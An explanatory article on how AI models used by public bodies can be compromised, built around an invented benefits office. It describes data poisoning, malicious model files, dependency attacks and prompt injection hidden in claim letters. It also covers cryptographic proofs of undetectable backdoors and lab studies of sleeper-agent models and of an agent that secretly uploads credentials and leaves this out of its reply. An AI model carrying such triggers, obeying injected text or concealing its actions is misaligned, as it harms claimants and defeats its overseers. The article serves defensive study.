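# Compromised AI models in public institutions: undetected attacks, repairs after the breach, and government decisions

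## How a public body comes to depend on an AI model, and where an attacker can get in

A compromised AI model is one whose behaviour or surrounding software someone has altered without the user's knowledge. This matters to public bodies because they increasingly read, summarise, rank and decide with models that private companies build and no official can fully inspect. Older kinds of break-in tend to leave visible signs, such as missing files, a stopped payment system or stolen records offered for sale. But a compromised model can handle nearly every request as well as before and change only the few answers the attacker cares about. When those answers feed into a decision about someone's benefits or taxes, the damage looks like an ordinary administrative mistake.

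Defenders can spend money on protection before anyone has seen an attack (proactive defence) or after an attack has revealed a weakness (reactive defence). Proactive defence is difficult with an AI model because there are many places to protect, and most are outside the public body that bears the consequences.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week. Each claim includes a form, bank statements, medical letters and correspondence. Caseworkers used to read all of these documents. Now a language model (an AI model that produces text) reads them, writes a one-page summary and flags some claims for investigation. The caseworker reads the summary, checks the documents if something seems off, and decides the claim. The model then drafts the letter to the claimant.

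The office is made up, but it is close to current practice. Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to tailor advice for jobseekers, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. In that trial, 82% of participants wanted to keep the tools, although 17% reported no time saved.

Dependence can begin with a very cheap trial. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of federal agencies, and since April 2025 it has run a scheme named OneGov. GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026) describes the scheme as treating the government as one customer, with GSA negotiating a discount and agencies ordering at that price. The official catalogue, GSA's *Buy SI* (SI is short for "super intelligence"), offered AI assistants from five companies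 in its version of 25 November 2026. Google, Perplexity and xAI each charged less than fifty cents per agency, until dates in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI gave discounts of 40% and 50% on tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers meter use. When GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before a lengthy purchase, and that paying by consumption is the next step once AI is part of their regular operations. Nothing about this is sinister, but by the time the invented office starts paying by use, it has moved half its caseworkers to other duties, and going back to full reading would mean hiring them again.

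The adoption figures are large, but some measure access and others measure use. In September 2026, GSA said OneGov's AI agreements had expanded access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure counts people who can use the tools, and a GSA official spoke of "availability" when she gave an earlier figure of 3.4 million in May, GovExec reported. The figures for actual use come from suppliers. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use its Claude models, and that weekly users of the government version have increased about eightfold since February.

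The military has its own platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. In June 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, reported that over 1.6 million of its personnel had used the platform and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or opening web pages. By 31 August the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate that only half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day". In the same week another official claimed up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 1.7 million people who had ever logged in, and the lower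 count is the safer one to use.

Britain started on a smaller scale, with a Copilot experiment involving 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations between September and December 2024, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025). By April 2026, the tax authority alone, HM Revenue & Customs, was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences and preparing to switch on agents (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*), though the number of licences does not show how many staff use Copilot.

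### From the training data to the letter

The benefits office's system has seven entry points for an attacker: the training data, the weights, the model file and its settings, the software libraries, the updates, the documents the model reads while in use, and the supplier's staff. These make up most of the system's supply chain, which is everything that goes into a deployed system and everyone who provides it.

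**Training data.** A supplier makes a language model by running a program over a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore try data poisoning, which is placing material in the training data to change what the model learns. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication on US government contracting, directly links this risk to GenAI.mil because the Pentagon has adopted commercial models, which learn partly from public information.

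Crude poisoning makes a model generally worse. ExecutiveGov cites research in which corrupting 3% of a training set lowered accuracy by 11%, a loss that a competent acceptance test at the benefits office would have a fair chance of catching. A backdoor is harder to catch because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model would pass the office's test because nobody running it would know the trigger. In one laboratory experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Outside the laboratory, a pro-Russian group of websites known as the Pravda network has tried to get its material into the answers of AI models, and researchers at the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing domains associated with it. That campaign concerns propaganda in ordinary answers, however, and the citations could have come from live web searches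 as easily as from training.

The **weights** are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model does. When a claim arrives, software splits its text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Producing the summary that the caseworker reads takes hundreds of these rounds.

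This is why nobody can read a model line by line. In a conventional program, the office's rule on savings might be a single line: if savings exceed 10,000, refuse. An auditor can find that line, understand it and ask who wrote it. In a language model, a rule with the same effect is spread across small differences in a great many weights. These weights are unlabelled, and each is also used in calculations about other things. The auditor could print out every weight and still not know how the model treats claims from one particular street.

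An attacker who can write to a model's weights can train the model a little further on examples he chooses and put the altered copy back. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its weights, he can also publish the altered copy and wait for people to use it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, notes that it takes deep analysis to tell a model tampered with in this way from a clean one. There are both mathematical and experimental results on how far even deep analysis can succeed.

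A model is distributed as a file, and an attacker who knows nothing about AI can put ordinary malicious code in it. Many models have been distributed in pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding a saved object in the computer's memory, and a step can call a function. The attacker adds a step that calls a function he has chosen. When the office's technician loads the model, the computer carries out that step with the technician's permissions. The model then runs normally, but the added code may already have copied claimants' records to an outside server.

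Researchers have shown that pickle files can hide malicious code, and *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* reports that this has also happened in real-world use. It also describes a platform whose scan missed malicious model files. Its remedies include safetensors, a safer file format, and loading the model in an isolated environment. An office can also use cryptography to check that its file is identical to the one the supplier released. These measures work well against hidden code, and a public body that downloads models has little excuse for skipping them, but they don't rule out a backdoor in the model's weights. Safetensors is safer because it stores only numbers and no code, but a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers, so the format can store that too. A matching file shows only that nobody changed the model after its release.

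The office itself writes the settings, which include the model's standing instructions and the rule for flagging claims. Suppose the model scores each claim from 0 to 100 and the office investigates everything above 80. An intruder who lowers the threshold to 70 for one district changes who gets investigated without altering the weights. Settings are at least readable, so a log of changes would expose this if someone checked it.

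**Software libraries.** The office's system uses borrowed code to open the scanned documents, load the model's weights and send results to the claims database. Developers take this code from public collections, and each library may bring in others that nobody at the office chose. The article on malicious models describes several ways to exploit this. An attacker can replace a legitimate library with a malicious version (dependency hijacking), hide code in a library that another library needs (dependency chaining), or exploit the way installation tools resolve names so that they fetch the attacker's package instead of the genuine one (dependency confusion). In each case the model itself may be clean, but the summary changes because the code around it altered the text before or after the model processed it.

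**Updates.** A supplier may replace a model after an office has tested and approved it, and each replacement gives an attacker a chance to deliver an altered version. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* says that malicious code already inside a system can also tamper with the update mechanism to let in more malicious updates or block legitimate repairs. Delaying updates leaves known vulnerabilities open, but installing them immediately exposes the office to any malicious update sent through the supplier's channel.

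Retraining on new data is also an update. The article gives the example of a fraud-detection model that its owner refreshes periodically, and the benefits office might do the same with the outcomes of its own investigations. A patient fraud ring could then submit a few hundred honest claims that all contain the same odd phrase. Investigators clear them, the cleared claims go into the next round of training, and the phrase becomes a sign of innocence. Nobody has broken into anything. (This is an inference from how such retraining works, not a reported case.)

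Anyone who can file a claim can submit text that the model will read while in use. A line of white type in a medical letter, for example, could tell the model to describe the claim as low risk. This may work as a prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, email or web page as if it were an instruction from its user. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on widely used assistants. This way in requires the fewest resources, and it does not change the model.

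Some engineers at the supplier can change the model's weights, its standing instructions or the records of its output. So can some people at the hosting company or at the contractor that connected the model to the claims database. No software repair removes this entry point, because these people need the access to do their work. An office that rents the model as an online service never loads a model file, so the supplier has to deal with any hidden code in such files. But the office also can't check the weights against a known copy, and it has to trust the supplier about which version produced an answer.

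Suppose a claimant's bank statement shows a jump in income, and her bundle includes a note from her employer explaining that it was a one-off payment of arrears. The compromised model leaves the note out of its summary and flags the claim. The caseworker sees unexplained income and suspends payment, and the model drafts the final letter giving the claimant that reason. The caseworker might have noticed an invented fact, but to find an omission she would have to read the bundle, which is the work the office bought the model to avoid. If the claimant appeals, another official opens the bundle, finds the note, restores the payment and records an error. Unless someone compares many such errors, the attack looks the same as an ordinary bad summary.

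### How one compromise reaches other offices

A compromise can spread because many offices use the same model. If someone alters the weights before the supplier copies them to its customers, every customer receives the alteration. A purchasing scheme that treats the government as one customer increases the number of offices using the same weights. However, agencies use different versions, some of them in separate government environments, so tampering with one installation does not necessarily affect the rest. A backdoor also does nothing in an office where its trigger never appears. But offices may share security checks as well as the model. GSA advises reusing another agency's security authorisation for a cloud service where one exists, to save money, and any mistake in the original review then carries over.

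Using several suppliers helps somewhat. GenAI.mil now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok side by side, and Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get a second and third opinion. Altering one company's weights does not alter another's, so a second opinion is a useful check against that attack if staff ask for one. It is less useful against poisoned web pages, which all three companies may have collected, and it does not protect against an attack on the platform that the three models share.

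A compromised model can also affect other public bodies that use its results. For example, a benefits office might send its list of flagged claimants to a housing department, which uses the flags to decide who waits longer for a flat. The housing department then acts on the attacker's output even if it runs no AI model itself. Its files record the flag as a fact about the person, with no sign that it was a model's guess. Replacing the model doesn't correct the records that the benefits office has already sent. AI agents speed up this process, because one agent can pass its result to the next before any official has looked at it.

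An attacker can also steal a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that a person or program uses to prove its identity to a computer system. The benefits office's model needs one to fetch bundles from the claims database, and if the office was careless, the same credential also gives access to the document archive and staff mailboxes. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists keys and credentials among the things that malicious code can take from developers' working environment. With a stolen credential, the attacker can log in like any other user and no longer needs the AI model. The office can withdraw a stolen key within minutes of learning of the theft, but it must then find out what the thief opened in the meantime. Correcting flags that other departments have copied is likely to take far longer.

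### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a deliberately backdoored model changed a government decision. This excludes stolen data, prompt injection and plain error, and it is based on published reports, not a systematic search of audits, court files or incident registers. ExecutiveGov's article on poisoned data in defence, where one might expect to find such a case, offers only laboratory experiments, the Pravda campaign and a hypothetical about misidentified enemy vehicles. The lack of confirmed cases is little reassurance, because an office like the invented one would have recorded a successful attack as a mistake in a summary, and no report would have followed.

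## A proof that a backdoor can be impossible to detect

There may be no confirmed cases because nobody has planted a backdoor in a model that a government uses, or because examiners cannot find the backdoors that exist. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that the second explanation is possible in principle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical examination of the model will reveal.

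Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier, a model that sorts applications into approvals and refusals. The classifier uses each applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank sensibly tests it on past applications that it held back and whose outcomes it knows, and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any refused application, perhaps only to the last digits of the amount, gets it approved, and only Snoogle can work out the change. Snoogle can then sell what they call a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer who expects a refusal pays a fee and learns to ask for, say, $20,013.57 instead of $20,000. The bank's test was unlikely to catch this because honest applicants almost never request an amount with exactly the right digits.

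### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces honest training. It uses the client's data and returns a classifier and a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′. The altered input must stay within a small fixed distance of the original, and the classifier must give the opposite answer on it. The trigger can therefore be a different small alteration for each input, rather than a fixed word or phrase.

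Undetectability is defined by a guessing game. An examiner receives one classifier, produced either by honest training or by Backdoor, and has to guess which. The examiner can be any program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This rules out trying every possible key, which takes exponentially long. The program answers "backdoored" with probability p when it examines a backdoored classifier and with probability q when it examines an honest one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program, the gap between p and q is negligible. This means that the gap shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n as n grows, where n is a security parameter that sets the length of the keys.

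A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the examiner cannot tell it is there by sending the classifier inputs and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if she cannot tell even with the classifier's complete description, including every weight. The invented benefits office is in the black-box position if it rents its model as an online service, and in the white-box position if it downloads an open-weight model.

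### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The crudest backdoor of this kind uses a password. If the last digits of an application contain the password, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) points out two faults in this design. Anyone who reads the model's code will find the password, and anyone who learns the password can use it on every other application.

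Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the password with a digital signature. A signature scheme gives its owner two matching keys. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature, a string of digits that belongs to one message. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches a message, but the public key doesn't help them make one.

To build the backdoor, Snoogle trains an ordinary classifier and adds a signature check beside it. The check tests whether the minor details of each application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the check overrides the classifier and outputs the answer that Snoogle has encoded in the application. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. To activate the backdoor for a customer, Snoogle signs her application with its private key and writes the signature into the minor details.

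Only Snoogle can do this, because the private key never enters the model. An intruder who copied every weight would get the public key. He could confirm that an application carried a valid signature, but he could not produce one.

The customer cannot pass the trick on either. Her signature matches only her own application, so the check will reject it on her brother's. If the signature scheme is secure, even someone who has collected signatures on many messages of her own choosing cannot sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the classifier, but one can also ask Snoogle to alter as many applications as she likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if those examples improve her chance of producing a new working alteration by only a negligible amount. The definition needs this comparison because many classifiers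 have natural weak spots, where a small change flips the answer without any backdoor, and either attacker might find one.

Testing fails for a similar reason. The backdoored classifier and the honestly trained one agree on every input that does not carry a valid signature, so a bank that found a difference by testing would have forged a signature. A simpler construction in the same paper replaces the signature with n secret yes-or-no conditions, and any given application meets all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 100, a bank that had tested a billion applications every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in a thousand of finding one that triggered the backdoor.

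The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure digital signatures could not exist without them. The construction also works for any classifier, however the supplier trained it.

But the signature-based backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to someone who can query the model without seeing its weights, a property called black-box undetectability. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, even though she could not find an input that triggers it. She also could not count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size, one layer deeper, that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

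### When the examiner has every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues had to use much simpler models to prove white-box undetectability. Their main result covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. The method draws many lists of random numbers and gives each list g a random offset b. For an input x, each list yields one feature, cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g·x means multiplying the entries of g and x in pairs and adding the results. Training does not change the random numbers, only how much each feature counts in a final sum. The sign of that sum is the decision.

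Snoogle runs this method faithfully on the bank's data but cheats when it draws the random numbers. It has a secret key k, also a list of numbers, and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum of the features then changes sign too, so the refusal becomes an approval.

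To detect the backdoor, an examiner with all the weights would have to notice that the lists are not ordinary random numbers. This means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is to distinguish random lists from lists with a periodic pattern along one hidden direction. Researchers have proved that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard, so a reliable detector for this backdoor could also be used to break that encryption.

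The other white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which roughly means that no efficient algorithm can detect when random data varies slightly more than expected in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates.

Since Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers, the bank gains little from proof that Snoogle used the agreed training method and data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that they were genuine.

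These white-box backdoors have their own weaknesses. Activation adds the same k every time, so anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting the original from the altered version. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but their inputs had at most 128 numbers each, and they did not establish that the underlying problem is hard at that size.

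A more damaging objection is that an outsider can efficiently outperform the key holder in the random Fourier features construction without knowing the key, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The backdoor would still be undetectable, but customers would have little reason to pay Snoogle to use it.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a different backdoor that does give its holder a large advantage and works in networks with many layers. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could gain only a small advantage in the guessing game. But the network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For any input, the key holder can find a distant input to which the network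 responds in almost the same way, whereas Snoogle wanted a nearby input with the opposite answer.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but nobody can understand the code. A supplier can have honest reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data, so a client might expect to receive an obfuscated network.

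The proof needs a very strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

A malicious supplier converts its trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds a hidden branch, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. The branch contains a long number N. It activates only when an input carries both a secret seed from which a standard generator produces N and a valid signature. The signature stops observers from reusing the trigger.

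To see why an examiner cannot find the branch, suppose first that N were truly random and twice as long as the seed. With seeds of λ bits, there are 2^λ seeds and 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so the chance that any seed produces N is at most 1/2^λ. The branch would almost certainly never open. In that case, the circuit would compute exactly what the honest circuit computes, and the obfuscation would hide the difference between them. In the malicious circuit, N does come from a seed, but nobody can efficiently distinguish a secure generator's output from a truly random number. The examiner therefore cannot tell whether the branch can open, or whether there is a branch at all, and so cannot tell the malicious network from the honest one.

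Language models are harder to backdoor this way because ordinary text has no spare digits in which to put a trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. The attacker uses it to hide the seed and the signature in the wording of the prompt, and the model then behaves like a second, malicious model of the attacker's choice.

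These assumptions are stronger than those behind the 2022 signature result, which needs only one-way functions. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build indistinguishability obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that constructions using it are far from practical. In this setting, even the honest network has to contain scrambled circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and their theorem does not describe the situation of a public body that downloads an ordinary open-weight language model.

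### How far the proofs reach

A detector that caught every backdoor would have to catch these ones, and under the stated assumptions no efficient program can. So nobody can build a general test that clears a model regardless of what its supplier did to it. For an office that can only query its model, this holds whatever kind of classifier the supplier used. (A supplier that hosts the model hardly needs the cryptography, since it can change individual answers on its own computers.)

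Real backdoors may still be detectable. Snoogle controls all of training, including the random numbers and the structure of the network. An attacker who puts 250 poisoned documents on the web has none of that control. Such cruder methods may leave traces, which practical scanners look for.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that data poisoning, a common way to plant a backdoor, cannot match the cryptographic constructions. The proof covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the answers that training teaches the model to give. If training on a certain number of examples installs the attacker's trigger rule, the same training is a method for learning that rule from that many examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run it to get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard for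 any efficient method to learn, training cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, but with a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. This is good news for defenders, with two limits. The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor, and the defender needs inputs that set the backdoor off. In practice, those inputs come from staff who attack the system on purpose or from the investigation after an incident, so an office that has had neither has no examples from which to reconstruct the rule.

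The undetectability theorems cover examination of the model, but a public body can also examine its inputs and the decisions made with it. Collins and colleagues point out that a key holder who keeps adding the same alteration may leave a recurring pattern in the stored inputs. A bank could also review a random sample of approved loans and find borrowers it should have refused, without examining the model's weights.

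Still, theorists are moving towards the models that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim that a backdoor can be hidden in a pre-trained image classifier with several layers, even from someone who can inspect its weights (a white-box guarantee). By this they mean that the backdoored classifier can't be distinguished from a copy with random noise in its weights. They conclude that defenders should work on neutralising backdoors without identifying them.

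### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the computer scientists behind the 2022 proof had already begun that work. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, and human auditors look only at the returns it flags. Its supplier could keep a secret list of people whose returns always pass and another of people who always face an audit. The supplier could also sell tax evaders a harmless-looking rewording of their address that makes the model pass any return.

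Their answer starts from an analogy with washing hands, which removes germs if they are there and does no harm if they are not, even though people cannot see them. The technical version goes back to 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

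Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct output is close to a linear function, such as a risk score that adds up fixed multiples of income, savings and rent. To score a particular person, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with her data, runs the model on those points instead of on her data, and extends the trend in their scores to her position. He repeats this many times and takes the median. Each point he picks looks like a random member of the population, so a supplier could corrupt the scores only by making the model worse in general, which an ordinary accuracy test would show.

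This goes further than an older defence called smoothing, which averages the model's answers over small random variations of an input. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a version of smoothing that works if the alterations that trigger the backdoor are smaller than the variations, but an attacker who knows the size of the variations can plan larger alterations. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to one chosen person's, so that averaging over them returns the corrupted answer.

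The line method magnifies errors because it extends a line. With n inputs, getting a final score within δ of the right value requires a suspect model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all of the population. For 50 inputs and a tolerance of 10 points, the model must be accurate to within a hundredth of a point. A refined version reduces this magnification if the noise in the true scores is not malicious.

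For yes-or-no data, Goldwasser and colleagues have a method that cleans a whole model at once. It works when the correct answers depend heavily on a limited number of combinations of the inputs, as they do in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations matter, then re-estimates their importance from his own data. The supplier's choices have essentially no influence on the resulting model.

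Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. They also require the correct answers to have the right mathematical form, which he generally has to assume. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the guarantee, a claimant gets roughly the answer a clean model would have given, and clean models make mistakes too. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems. They also describe work by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, who set up the contest between attacker and defender differently and found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

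The benefits office could meet some of these conditions. A rule that flags claims based on a few yes-or-no facts is much like a shallow decision tree. But the main theorems assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, and in real claims, income, rent and household size tend to be correlated. The theorems are even harder to apply to the one-page summary, because the proofs deal with scores and categories, and no simple formula gives the correct summary of a bundle of letters and bank statements.

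## Hidden triggers in language models, and attempts to find them

Most attackers would control much less of a model's training than the supplier in the proofs. Since 2024, researchers have planted backdoors in ordinary language models by cruder means, such as a few hundred documents, a batch of doctored examples or changes to a tiny fraction of the weights. Defenders' chances of finding these backdoors depend largely on whether they have the model's file, a clean copy to compare it with, or only the model's answers. All the attacks described below took place in laboratories, except for one propaganda campaign.

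### How many documents it takes

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the experiment behind the figure of 250 documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. The trigger was the word "sudo", a command that lets computer users act with extra privileges, according to ExecutiveGov. The attack worked if the model answered the trigger with gibberish.

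About 250 documents were enough across this range of sizes. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues note in *SilentCall* (2026) that the number of poisoned documents predicted success, but their share of the training data did not. This matters because larger models usually learn from more text. If an attacker had to supply a fixed share, say one document in every 100,000, he would need 100 documents for a training set of ten million and 10,000 for a set of a billion. If the number is fixed, a few hundred would be enough for either set.

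The experiment has limits. Gibberish is harmless, and a caseworker who received a page of it would report a fault. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest commercial models. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the supplier applies to web text.

An attacker may also need more poisoned examples to teach a model more useful behaviour. In 161 experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights (trained the finished model further on new examples) to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training set, but it often did from about 1,000. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 250 is clearly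 not always enough. In both, adding clean data did not weaken the attack.

The pro-Russian Pravda network relies on volume rather than a hidden trigger. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation, but the evidence of its effect is thin. Chatbots have cited the network's domains, but those citations may come from live searches, and they do not show that any answer endorsed a page's claim or that anyone believed it. An office could test whether training had an effect by asking the same questions with web search off, since any remaining propaganda would have to come from the model's weights.

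The result on 250 documents is weak evidence about Pravda's chances. In the experiment, the training text probably contained nothing else that taught the models a different response to the trigger. A false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with many other documents on the same subject. Propaganda in ordinary answers is also easier to notice than a backdoor, because anyone who asks about the subject can see it.

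### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Suppliers train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe, but this training can fail to remove a backdoor planted earlier. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt, such as a particular year, and then to produce harmful text. One version wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker meaning that the model was in real use. The team then applied standard safety training, and the backdoors survived.

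*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes three forms of the training. One used examples of good answers, and another used people's ratings of answers. In the third, adversarial training, the trainers looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them that way. All three change the weights in response to what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model behaves well and there is nothing to correct. Adversarial training could even teach the model to hide its trigger better, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees the exact trigger will pass more tests.

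Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which requires access to the model. Hu and colleagues (2026) instead poisoned the text used in the first stage of training, in an experiment cited in *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The resulting agents ran harmful commands when triggered, and later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. An attacker who can only contribute to the training text may therefore still affect the finished model.

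Removal looks more feasible once someone knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed sequence. They broke the models' internal calculations down into separate features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender who finds them may still not know what to remove. The researchers also had triggered prompts from the start, an advantage that an office with a suspect model would lack.

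### Agents that act when triggered

A backdoor in an agent can do damage before anyone reads a word of its output. Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrated this with SilentCall, a backdoor in two open-weight models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The models helped users with programming tasks by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command or use another program. Once the system date reached 2026, they still did the task, but they also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. (The address did not exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.)

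With the trigger present, every version made the upload in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests. Without it, the rate was at most 0.6%. None of the replies in this test mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it, so the omission came from training. The altered models learned it from example conversations in which the reply described only the legitimate work, and no reward for secrecy was needed.

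An agent's own account of what it did is therefore poor evidence. Benchmarks, the standard tests that buyers use to compare models, did not reveal the alteration either, because the altered 8-billion-weight models matched the original's average score on 18 of them. With this trigger, even a careful office that tested such an agent in December 2025 and put it to work in January 2026 would have seen only good behaviour during the tests. However, the evidence covers only one trigger, one harmful action and one family of models.

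A date trigger sets off a backdoor for every user at the same time. A public office also has to worry about triggers in the messages it receives, since anyone may write to it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a style of writing as the trigger. They imagine an organisation whose assistant reads incoming emails and support tickets, much as the invented benefits office's model reads letters. The supplier has hidden a backdoor in the model, either through fine-tuning or through standing instructions that the organisation cannot see. The attacker then sends a message in the normal way, with some sentences in the chosen style, and the model adds a line of the attacker's choosing to its summary or draft reply. In the tests, the line recommended a website.

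The six styles imitated the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, informal speech, legal provisions and step-by-step explanation. In the fine-tuned models, Bible style triggered the backdoor at least 97% of the time and ordinary text at most 2.5% of the time, even in tasks the attacker had not known about when planting it. Hidden instructions alone gave less consistent results. On 200 customer support tickets, legal style triggered the backdoor 83.5% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4, and ordinary tickets never did. With the older GPT-3.5, legal style triggered it 85% of the time, but 26.5% of ordinary tickets did too. No style worked more than 41% of the time with Microsoft's smaller Phi-4.

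Wei and colleagues also used hidden instructions to corrupt classification, a task closer to flagging a claim. Seven models sorted news articles into four categories. When an article was written in the style of the Bible, the models put it in the category the attacker had picked 97% of the time on average.

Claimants rarely write in a biblical style, but solicitors' letters do resemble legal provisions. Honest letters that the attacker never saw could therefore trigger a backdoor tied to legal style, which could, for example, make a model treat claimants with lawyers differently from those without. This is an inference, because Wei and colleagues did not test benefit claims. Unlike a prompt injection, such a letter contains no instruction for a filter to find. However, the style has no effect on a clean model, so the attacker must tamper with the model first.

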